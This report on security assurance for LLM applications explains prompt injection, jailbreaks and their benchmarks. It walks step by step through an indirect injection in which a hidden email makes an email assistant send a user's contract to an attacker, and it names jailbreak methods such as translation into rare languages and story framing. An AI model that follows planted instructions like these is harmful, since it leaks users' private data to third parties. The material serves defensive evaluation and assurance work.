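# Security assurance for applications built on large language models

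## How applications built on language models are attacked

Security assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system meets its security properties under stated assumptions about the attacker. Engineers have sought it for operating systems and payment networks for decades, but applications built on large language models pose the problem in a new form. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that continues a text one fragment at a time. Companies now build LLMs into search engines, coding tools and office software, where the models process text written by strangers and the models' output can send messages, run code or move money. Someone who writes even a small part of the text a model processes can sometimes influence what the software does.

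### What the application consists of

An LLM-integrated application is a software product in which an LLM processes input and influences what the software does. If the model also chooses and calls tools over several steps, the application is an agent. The running example is a simple agent, an assistant that reads a user's incoming email and files and can send email.

The model is only one part of an application, and the developer often rents it from another company. The developer writes instructions, called the system prompt, that describe the application's job and its limits. For an email assistant, they might include "you help the user manage correspondence". When the user types a request, the software fetches relevant emails and files and gives the model tools to search the mailbox, open a file or send a message. Permissions determine what those tools can access or change. The Australian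 Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, adds memory and planning routines to this list of components and warns that each one gives attackers another way in. One of its examples of an overly broad permission is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

All these kinds of text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, each message consists of a reserved opening token, a header that names the message's role, the content, and a closing token. When messages conflict, the model should prioritize them by role in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message.)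 To use a tool, the model outputs a call that ends in another reserved token. The software then stops the model, runs the function, appends the result to the same sequence as a tool message, and restarts the model. An email that the assistant fetches therefore appears in the same sequence as the developer's instructions, after them and under the role with the lowest priority.

But the model learned that ranking in training, and no separate code enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the labels matter. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that only the label differed. Then they labelled a whole conversation as the user's and ran the probes on it. The probes still classified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning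 as the model's reasoning, so style outweighed the label when the two conflicted. A developer can keep the reserved tokens out of an incoming email, but has no comparable way to keep out a style of writing.

### The basic terms

Prompt injection is input text that makes the model act against the intent of the developer or user. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in, for example to make the email assistant print its developer's confidential instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the application reads, such as an email from a stranger. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built for the study. Most earlier work on such attacks had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

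A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids, such as a convincing phishing email. Usage of the term varies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the user but adds that indirect injections can use the same techniques. For the email assistant, who gets hurt matters more than the terminology. A jailbreaker is a user misusing the product, whereas an indirect injection comes from a third party and its victim is often the user.

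A security property is a statement of what must never happen, or must always hold, in the application. For example, a property for the assistant might be that the contents of a user's files never go to an address the user has not approved. This property protects privacy. NIST also lists attacks on integrity (the assistant follows instructions in an email to give a false summary) and on availability (one planted email makes the assistant useless for the rest of the inbox). Each of these needs a separate property.

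No security property holds against every attacker, so each one needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For example, a threat model might assume that the attacker wants one of the user's files, can send the user any number of emails and knows which assistant the user has, but has never seen the developer's instructions and cannot log in or alter the model. An assistant that protects the user's files from this attacker might still leak them to a colleague who can also edit documents in a shared folder.

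The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed. It means little without knowing whether it counts attacks or goals, and how many attempts were made. For example, testers of an assistant might pick 20 files to steal and try ten different emails for each. If six of the 200 emails work, each for a different file, the rate is 3% per email and 30% per file.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the application completes. If the assistant carries out 45 of 50 ordinary requests correctly, its utility is 90%. The two numbers should be considered together, because an assistant that refuses to open any email will leak nothing but will also fail every task that requires reading email.

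### One injection from email to leak

With those terms in hand, an attack on the assistant runs roughly as follows.

1. The attacker writes an email that looks like a routine question from a supplier. Somewhere in it, perhaps in white letters on a white background, is a passage meant for the assistant, asking it to find a certain contract and mail it to an outside address.
2. The mail server delivers the email like any other. The attacker has guessed no password and broken into nothing.
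3. The next morning the user asks for a summary of new mail. The software adds this request to the developer's instructions and runs the model, which outputs a call to the mailbox tool.
4. The software runs the search and appends the results to the sequence, the attacker's email among them.
5. The model continues the sequence. If the planted passage has the same effect on it as a request from the user would, it outputs a call to the file tool, naming the contract.
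6. The software checks the permissions. The assistant may open the user's files, so the text of the contract joins the sequence too.
7. The model outputs a call to the sending tool, with the contract as the message and the attacker as the recipient. The software sends it.
8. The model writes the summary that the user asked for, and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The attack is hard to spot in the log because nothing crashed and the assistant had permission to make every tool call. The log shows an email assistant sending an email. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent. Its malicious actions run under a trusted identity, so the records look legitimate and people notice the attack late.

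Variants differ mostly in how the injected instructions reach the model and how the model sends out stolen text or the attack itself. Greshake and colleagues describe injections that wait on public web pages until a search retrieves them, and short ones that only direct the model to fetch a longer set of instructions. The model may then put the stolen text into a web address on the attacker's server, or email the malicious message to everyone in the user's address book, which makes it a worm.

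*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which an agent working on a legitimate "user task" reads data that directs it to a malicious "injection task". One injection task was to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The agent ran on a now-old Claude model from October 2024, and the testers often got it to comply with this and similar tasks.

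Steps 5 and 7 of the attack depend on the model outputting the calls that the attacker wants. Ordinary software then executes those calls, so restricting which calls the software will execute can limit what an injection achieves, whatever the model outputs.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Engineers new to prompt injection tend to compare it to SQL injection, which most of them know well. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the surname early, and the database executes whatever follows as part of the command. In both attacks, the attacker supplies data that the machine runs as an instruction.

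David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that likening the two is dangerous. The NCSC published the essay in December 2025. SQL injection has a complete remedy, the parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and passes the user's input, such as a surname, separately as a value for the gap. The database cannot interpret the surname as a command, whatever characters it contains. This works because a database engine distinguishes commands from values, and its code can keep them apart.

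An LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It computes a likely next token from all the tokens so far, whether they came from the developer's instructions or a stranger's email. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the sentence may well work. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions over data, mark the data as data, or scan it for suspicious passages. David C argues that these measures try to impose a distinction the technology lacks, so they make attacks harder without ruling them out. He therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection.

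He is a little too optimistic in writing that SQL injection is now rare on websites, since MITRE's 2025 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses still puts it second. Some developers fail to use the complete remedy, but one who uses it everywhere can stop worrying about that attack. Nobody building the email assistant has such a remedy. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the damage SQL injection did. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases already sat behind a large part of the web, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data in that decade.

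*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and lack an enforced separation between them. Once all text has passed into a shared representation, the model cannot reliably recover where a given piece came from. Untrusted text also enters the computation that decides what the model does next, and a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of wording the same request. The theorem does not rule out perfect prevention in a different type of architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates, which are research directions and not yet products. They include blocks of input that the model can use for information but that cannot change its goals or permissions.

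The proof draws a comparison with buffer overflows, an old flaw in which excess input spills into memory that controls the program. Programmers contained buffer overflows through decades of layered defences and, eventually, safer programming languages. David C would object that buffer overflows resemble SQL injection in this respect, since a processor can tell code from data. The two accounts agree about present-day models.

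### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different ancestor for prompt injection, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

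The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it was running on the customer's behalf. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file.

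The email assistant is a deputy of this kind. It holds the user's authority over files and outgoing mail, and it takes directions from a sequence that anyone with the user's address can add to. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" because Hardy's repair does not carry over to the model itself. A programmer could rewrite the compiler so that each request specifies whose authority lies behind it, but nobody can rewrite an LLM so that each output reliably does the same, because the request and its origin have already merged by the time the model produces anything. He concludes that developers should assume that confusion will happen and plan for the damage, which in the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. An LLM may be unsuitable for the job if that damage would be intolerable.

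### What training and filtering have changed

Attacks work far less often than they did. Developers now train models on examples of injected instructions, and many also use a filter to screen content before it reaches the model. Ye and colleagues, who criticise the current approach, report that standard injections planted in a web page now largely fail against most of the models they tested. CAISI likewise found an updated model much more resistant than its predecessor to attacks already in circulation. For someone who only wants newsletters summarised, this may be enough security, even without proof that the application is secure.

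The NCSC's argument still stands because it does not depend on how often attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have largely learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track where text comes from. In their experiments, an injection that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded where the plain version failed. When they kept the injection's argument but removed the imitated style, it lost most of its effectiveness.

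*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June 2026 talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, the volunteer body behind widely used lists of software weaknesses. Fogel said that models still cannot reliably enforce a boundary between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content, and that the risk has grown because a successful injection now triggers actions, where it once produced a bad answer. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, which is to build a threat model of an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services before deployment, and not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model.

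## Benchmarking, robustness testing and security assurance compared

Benchmarking, robustness testing and security assurance answer different questions for someone deciding whether to release the email assistant. Benchmarking measures how often a standard set of attacks succeeds against it. Robustness testing examines how badly a determined tester can make it fail. Security assurance addresses whether any attacker covered by the threat model can succeed at all, for example in stealing a file. Problems arise when people substitute one answer for another, most often by treating a low attack success rate on a benchmark as proof that an application is secure.

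### Definitions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its designers usually write the attacks before they know which applications will be tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, describes a benchmark as a sample from a declared distribution, which supports repeatable comparison under its own protocol. The protocol has to fix six things: what counts as a harmful outcome, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the result, how much the defence hinders legitimate users, and the exact configuration of the system. Attack success rates from protocols that differ on any of these may measure different quantities.

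Robustness testing is a search for inputs that make one particular system fail. The tester chooses the next attack based on how the assistant responds. When people or programs play the attacker, this is usually called red teaming. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim as going beyond model benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole systems. Testing the whole system matters a great deal for the email assistant, because a leak requires the mailbox, the file tool and the sending tool as well as the model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) adds that a fixed list of examples cannot cover every risk or focus on the weaknesses of one target.

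But searching for failures makes comparison harder. According to *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), red teams are good at finding vulnerabilities but often lack standard scoring, so a developer may struggle to tell whether a new version is better than the last. The number of failures a red team finds also doesn't show how common failures are, because the team went looking for them.

This report defines security assurance as justified confidence that security properties hold under a stated threat model. The definition follows NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), which treats assurance as the grounds for that confidence and requires objective evidence that reduces uncertainty to an acceptable level. The evidence must support judgments about what the system "cannot do, will not do, or cannot be forced to do". NIST adds that compliance, functional tests or penetration tests are not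 enough on their own.

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes security assurance at Google as an effort across several teams to reach high confidence that the company's controls accurately enforce its security policies. The paper compares this work to quality assurance in a factory, which inspects both the products and the processes that make them. The four functions it discusses are red teaming, vulnerability management, threat intelligence, and detection and response. Robustness testing is therefore only part of assurance, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise calls red teaming a small part of a more complete set of tools.

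Assurance claims come in two strengths. The stronger, from NIST's *System Assurance* glossary entry, is confidence that a system is "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". The weaker, from NIST's 2022 guidance, is that a system is "adequately secure", meaning that it meets a minimum tolerable level of security and that any further improvement would require disproportionate money or time, or too great a loss of performance. The weaker claim leaves a residual risk that someone must accept or refuse. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some attacks will succeed and judges an assurance argument by how well the system deals with them. An assistant that relies on its model to resist injected text can hardly support the stronger claim, because no such model resists reliably.

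| | Benchmarking | Robustness testing | Security assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacks | The benchmark's designers, in advance and for every system | A tester, in response to the system under test | Nobody: the claim covers every attack the threat model allows |
| Result | The average success rate over the set | The most successful attack found within a budget | An argument that no allowed attack succeeds, or that the remaining risk is acceptable |
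| Conclusion | One system did better than another on these attacks | The system is at least this vulnerable | The property holds under the stated assumptions |
| How it goes wrong | Developers tune their systems to the set, or real attackers use other attacks | The tester gives up too early, and readers take the lack of findings for security | The property, the threat model or some other assumption is wrong |

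### An average, a maximum and a universal statement

Notation makes the differences easier to see. Let *a* be an attack, meaning everything that one attacker sends, whether one email or a thousand. A model's output is partly random, so the same attack may succeed once and fail when repeated. Let V(*a*) be the probability that *a* makes the assistant violate its security property. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows.

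A benchmark with *n* attacks estimates an average:

(V(*a*₁) + V(*a*₂) + … + V(*a*ₙ)) / *n*

Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so testers run each attack once or a few times and average the outcomes.

In robustness testing, let T be the set of attacks that the tester tried before the time, money or patience ran out. The result is the largest value in that set:

max V(*a*), for *a* in T

Every attack in T is also in A, so the largest value in A is at least as high as the largest in T. The result is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the assistant is, and a bigger budget can raise it but never lower it. This holds only if the tester stays inside the threat model. A tester who studies the model's internal activity, which the real attacker cannot see, may find attacks outside A. The tester should also rerun the most successful attack, because the best of many random outcomes is partly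 luck. For example, an email that worked on its only trial has a V above 0, but perhaps only slightly.

Assurance supports a universal statement:

∀*a* ∈ A: V(*a*) ≤ ε

This means that for every attack *a* in A, the probability of success is at most ε (epsilon), the highest probability that the person responsible will tolerate. Setting ε to 0 gives the strong claim. A higher value gives a simple version of the residual-risk claim, though a full version would also consider how many people are likely to attack and how much harm a leak would do. Because *a* includes everything the attacker sends, the attacker cannot get around the limit by sending more emails.

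The universal statement that no attack succeeds with a probability above ε puts an upper bound on the highest attack success probability. Robustness testing puts a lower bound on the same quantity. A single attack with a success probability above ε refutes the statement.

In the earlier example, six of 200 test emails worked, for an average of 3%. Suppose a red teamer spends an afternoon rewording the best of the six until it works in 14 of 20 fresh trials. The maximum found is now about 70%, while the average is still 3%, and both numbers are valid. A company with determined enemies should plan for the 70%. Someone whom nobody is targeting might learn more from the average, provided that the test emails resemble the mail they actually get. *EvalSafetyGap* also points out that a high success rate under an adaptive attack, one designed against the specific system, does not necessarily describe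 the risk to ordinary users.

Universal statements also appear elsewhere in language model security. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) review the security of models that companies rent out over the internet, where a dishonest seller might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Their definition of service integrity requires that, for every request in a workload, the output stays within an agreed distance of what the contracted model would produce and the bill matches the published price, so a single overcharged request violates it. They point out that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect such a violation, so watching the service run cannot by itself establish the claim.

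### Security, reliability and harmlessness

Reliability concerns failures that no attacker deliberately causes. Suppose the assistant confuses two contacts with the same surname in one message out of 10,000. An average over ordinary mail describes this failure well, and the user may decide to accept it. But an attacker who learns which wording triggers the confusion will put it in every email, and the one-in-10,000 rate will no longer apply.

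Official definitions differ on whether to separate accidental errors from deliberate attacks. One definition in NIST's *security assurance* glossary entry lists protection against unintentional errors separately from resistance to intentional penetration. NIST's 2022 guidance puts both under "security", which it defines as freedom from conditions that can cause an unacceptable loss of assets, a definition deliberately aligned with that of safety. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues go further and count a harmless user's accidental input as an attack, since motives are often ambiguous. This makes sense for staff who must clean up after a leak, whoever caused it. It works less well for estimating probabilities, because ordinary accidents happen at a fairly stable rate that engineers can measure, while attackers adapt to the defence.

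Security also differs from harmlessness, which means that a model's answers contain nothing dangerous or abusive. The stolen contract in the earlier example could go to the wrong recipient with a polite and accurate covering note, and nothing in the text would be harmful. Conversely, an assistant that writes an insulting poem at its user's request produces abusive text but leaks nothing. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, the most important distinction among adversarial prompts is between those that only elicit unsafe text and those that change what the application does.

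Both fields use the term "attack success rate", so readers of published results have to check what it measures. In *Jailbreak-Zero* it is the proportion of unsafe behaviours that the testers managed to elicit, which reveals little about whether an attacker could steal files. The categories can overlap, however. Zhou and colleagues treat a model's refusals as a security property because the provider promises them and users try to get around them. This seems reasonable as long as someone has written down both the promise and the kind of attacker the refusals are meant to withstand.

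### Turning a requirement into a claim

The requirement for the assistant is that the contents of a user's files never go to an address the user has not approved. As worded, this requirement is too vague to be true or false.

If "contents" means only exact copies, an attacker could ask for a summary or a translation instead. "Address" must also include web addresses, since a model can hide stolen text in a link. In *SoK*, a review of guarantees in software security, Böhme (2024) identifies the gap between the property people want and the version they can measure as one of the basic openings for attackers.

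The threat model needs similar care. The *Lifecycle* survey lists one attacker who controls outside content, such as emails, and another who submits many queries and uses the responses to improve the attack. It notes that one person can do both. Anyone who can buy the assistant and practise on their own copy can do this, so the claim should cover them.

The configuration includes the model version, the system prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the permissions of each tool. Zhou and colleagues add that a claim should state which layers of the service it covers, because a guarantee that holds in one layer can fail when that layer is combined with another. For example, providers save work by caching the beginnings of recent requests. If customers share the cache, one customer can test guesses about another's text by timing the responses. An audit they cite from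 the second half of 2024 found that seven of the 17 commercial providers examined shared caches between users. The assistant's developer cannot fix this and should state it as an assumption.

The time span is the easiest part to forget. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that without a time limit, nobody can refute a prediction that a system will be broken into, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet. With these gaps filled, the claim might read:

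> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, release 4.2 of the assistant, in the configuration on file, will not send text from a user's files, or any summary, translation or encoding of that text, to an email or web address that the user has not approved. This holds against any outsider who can send the user unlimited emails and practise on another copy of the assistant, but cannot log in as the user, change the software or the list of approved addresses, or learn anything from the model provider's servers.

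The claim stops applying when the model version changes, even if the developer considers the new version an improvement. On 1 April, people can check whether any leak came to light during the quarter, but finding none would not establish that no outsider could have caused one. Herley distinguishes between what will happen and what can happen. He reports using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, though few experts would call that password secure.

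### Four hard cases

Some benchmarks include an attacker that adapts. *AgentRedBench* (2026), for example, combines a benchmark with dynamic red teaming of agents connected to simulated business software. Such a benchmark might have 20 files to steal and an attacking program that rewrites its email after each failure, up to 50 times per file. The emails change, but the goals, the attacking program and the limit on attempts stay fixed. The program searches for the most successful attack on each file, and the benchmark averages the 20 best results. This average allows fair comparison between assistants, and each success exposes a real weakness. But the average is only a lower bound on an assistant's vulnerability, since a cleverer attacker might succeed where the program failed. Developers can also tune a defence to one attacking program, just as they can to a fixed list of attacks.

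A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a successful attack. Böhme argues that it guarantees a system to be at least as secure as the sum on offer. If a developer promises $5,000 for a stolen test file and nobody ever collects, stealing one may take at least $5,000 worth of effort, or nobody may have tried. Böhme also warns that an unimportant product can look secure merely because it attracts no scrutiny. An attacker may also find a buyer who pays more than the bounty. Brokers were offering $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete, lasting break-in to an Android phone or iPhone. An unclaimed bounty therefore does not show how much effort went into looking for an attack. Zhou and colleagues describe a more informative negative result for a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, because it comes with an estimate of the effort. Red teamers spent an estimated 3,000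 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, although this result concerns only one type of attack on one prototype.

A proof that software follows a policy can be correct even if the policy is not the one the user wanted. For example, suppose engineers prove that an assistant sends email only to addresses on an approved list, but the software adds anyone the user has replied to. An attacker can get onto the list by asking a friendly question and receiving a reply. The assistant can then send email to the attacker without violating the proven policy.

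Böhme cites Sancus and VRASED, two systems that isolate sensitive code on small devices, which their designers had presented as provably secure. Other researchers successfully attacked both, using seven attacker capabilities that the proofs had left out. Böhme also cites the operating system kernel seL4, whose developers proved that information could flow only as the policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that violated this property by extracting secrets through side effects of a processor's guesses about what to compute next. The policy was right, but the model left out that behaviour of the hardware. In both cases, the proofs gave real assurance, but only about the systems as modelled.

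Checking compliance doesn't involve attacking the system. An auditor who ticks "filters incoming email for injections" has confirmed that a filter exists, but not what gets through it. NIST considers compliance the weakest of three types of assurance, below tests and analysis and below structured reasoning that combines evidence about all the parts. It calls compliance a form of "veneer security", protection that only appears to work, but accepts that it can inform a judgment. A checklist can, for example, reveal that a developer forgot to restrict the sending tool.

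Checklists also tend to grow. According to Herley, this is because a successful attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can prove a measure unnecessary, since an unprotected system that hasn't been compromised yet still could be. Red teaming can itself become an item to tick off. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre.

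### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could object that this division is too neat, because all assurance of real software rests partly on tests. Even a proof about seL4 assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and people believe the manual because processors have behaved that way so far. Böhme concedes that the axioms behind a security proof are themselves generalisations from past observations. NIST includes testing among the sources of evidence for assurance and treats rigour as a matter of degree, with more required when a loss would be more serious. On this view, benchmarks, red teaming and proofs all lie on one scale of rigour, and "assurance" refers to the upper end.

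Confidence does come in degrees, as the objection says, but the claims still differ in their logic. If a seventh email out of the 200 succeeded, the benchmark average would rise from 3% to 3.5% and the developer could reasonably keep using that average, but a claim that no email can succeed would be refuted.

Tests also serve a different purpose in an assurance argument, where they support individual premises. For example, an argument might depend on a short piece of code that blocks messages to unapproved addresses. Engineers can test that code on its own, and they can reason about every input it might receive because it only compares an address with a list. Their tests support the premise that the code works, and the argument uses that premise to reach a conclusion about emails that nobody has tried. Running 10,000 hostile emails through the whole assistant gives no similar basis for a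 conclusion about untested emails.

Böhme proposes a cycle in which engineers prove a property, attack the real system, correct the proof's assumptions when an attack succeeds, and prove it again. Proving is useful even before the first attack. The work on seL4, for example, uncovered 144 bugs in early versions of the kernel. The cycle doesn't give engineers certainty, but they learn from each failure which assumption to repair.

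The sceptic has a stronger case when the security argument depends mainly on the model itself resisting attacks. No one knows how to reason about every email a model might receive, so tests are the only evidence available, and assurance becomes robustness testing with more documentation. This is common. Zhou and colleagues classified 20 defences meant to keep models following their instructions and policies. Fifteen offer only empirical evidence that they work, and five of the 20 had undergone a full evaluation against adaptive attacks.

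## What security benchmarks measure

An application's score on a security benchmark depends on the application and on choices that the benchmark's designers and the testers made. Test results are the only evidence for most defences inside the model, so anyone judging whether a 2% attack success rate is good needs to know those choices. AgentDojo is a convenient example because its designers described every part of it and researchers were still using it in 2026.

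### The parts of AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces for an agent: an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud files; a Slack chat server; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools that read or change it. The office workspace, which is closest to the email assistant, has 24 tools.

The legitimate user tasks include counting the appointments on a certain day, and the longest take up to 18 tool calls. One of the attacker's injection tasks is to send the user's Facebook security code to an outside address. The designers put the attack text in parts of the data where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. They also recorded which tool calls each user task requires, so they could put the attack where the agent will look.

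AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. Banking adds 144 (16 × 9), travel 140 (20 × 7) and Slack 105 (21 × 5), for a total of 629 security cases. These cases contain only 27 attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairs.

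After the agent has finished, a short program inspects the environment to decide whether each side achieved its goal. For the security code, it could look for an email to the attacker's address with the code in it. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. However, someone has to write a check for every task, and each check catches only what its author thought of.

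The benchmark produces three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without any malicious side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Most of the 2024 models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility when attacks were present.

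The other 2024 results are now out of date. The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, or 8% with a separate detector. But one finding still affects how to interpret a score. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. To check for this, testers can give the agent each injection task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If an agent completes 60% of the tasks that way, an attack success rate of 15% is about a quarter of the rate it achieves when asked directly.

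Benchmark results also depend on the attacker's goals. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. The same agent would therefore look safer on a benchmark full of such goals than on one full of goals that seem harmless.

### A benchmark made from competition attacks

AgentDojo's original attacks were generic, and people who are good at breaking models can write better ones. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, built its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from attacks that people had written for a competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's report on the model and its pre-release tests, describes the competition. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers on 28 scenarios, in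 which participants tried to make agents cause irreversible harm by leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. The agents were writing code, operating a computer through its screen, or calling tools.

After removing duplicates, the builders kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The benchmark's score is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts, usually 1, 10 or 15.

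Choosing attacks that transfer between models makes the benchmark hard but also slightly unfair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models that participants attacked, so some of the attacks were written with it in mind, and Anthropic warns that its score is not directly comparable. A model released after the competition has an advantage because it faces only attacks developed against other models. Its score shows how well it resists those attacks, but it would probably do worse in a new competition, where participants could target it directly.

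### Counting attempts or goals

An attack success rate can count attempts or goals, as in the earlier example of 200 emails and 20 files. With *n* goals and *K* attempts at each, the rate per attempt is:

successful attempts / (*n* × *K*)

The rate per goal, where *s*ᵢ is 1 if any attempt at goal *i* succeeded and 0 otherwise, is:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Anthropic reports success rates per attempt and per scenario for its coding test, which has 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the rate per scenario was 32.5%. A press release could accurately cite either rate.

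The success rates per attempt and per scenario can move in opposite directions. Anthropic ran the same test on another model, Claude Mythos 5, with and without probes, which are filters that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. This was most likely due to chance, since each run had only about 35 successes. Someone who saw only the scenario count might conclude that the probes had made the model less secure.

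### Judges and budgets

In an October 2026 study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured how much such choices can change a result. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests. The harm in a jailbreak is in the text, so a program cannot check whether the attack worked by inspecting a mailbox, and someone or something has to judge the response instead.

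The comparison covered three automated judges. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, rated how specific and convincing each response was, using the published StrongREJECT scoring instructions.

One of the eight methods translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. It ranked as the most effective of the eight attacks under the first two judging methods and the least effective under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

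The judges do not differ consistently in strictness, so readers cannot simply adjust for the difference. DeepInception, a method that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3-30B.

The attempt budget had a similar effect. On Vicuna, DeepInception initially succeeded on 32% of requests, and a method that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64%. However, DeepInception got one response per request, while the rephrasing method could get up to 25. When each was allowed at most five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rephrasing method fell to 16%. The budget may not be the whole cause, because the rephrasing method also went from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. Still, a security team would have prioritised a different attack under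 each set-up.

In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests in their original wording, without an attack, 100 times each. Qwen3-30B had counted no successes with a single response per request, but with 100 it counted at least one success for half of the requests. Keyword matching put the figure at 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text, and an informal check by hand put it at about 42%. A refusal on the first try therefore did not mean that the model would always refuse.

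The three models are small, and two of them are old. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting, and it helped create some of the attacks it judged. The researchers ran the full experiment only once and do not claim statistical significance. The percentages therefore should not be applied to current products, but the mechanisms do not depend on the models' age. A per-goal rate can only rise as attempts accumulate, and a judge that scores nonsense as success will make more of these errors as it sees more responses.

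Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the full protocol and checking the judge against independent labels. They also recommend sending unmodified requests under the same budget, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of asking 100 times.

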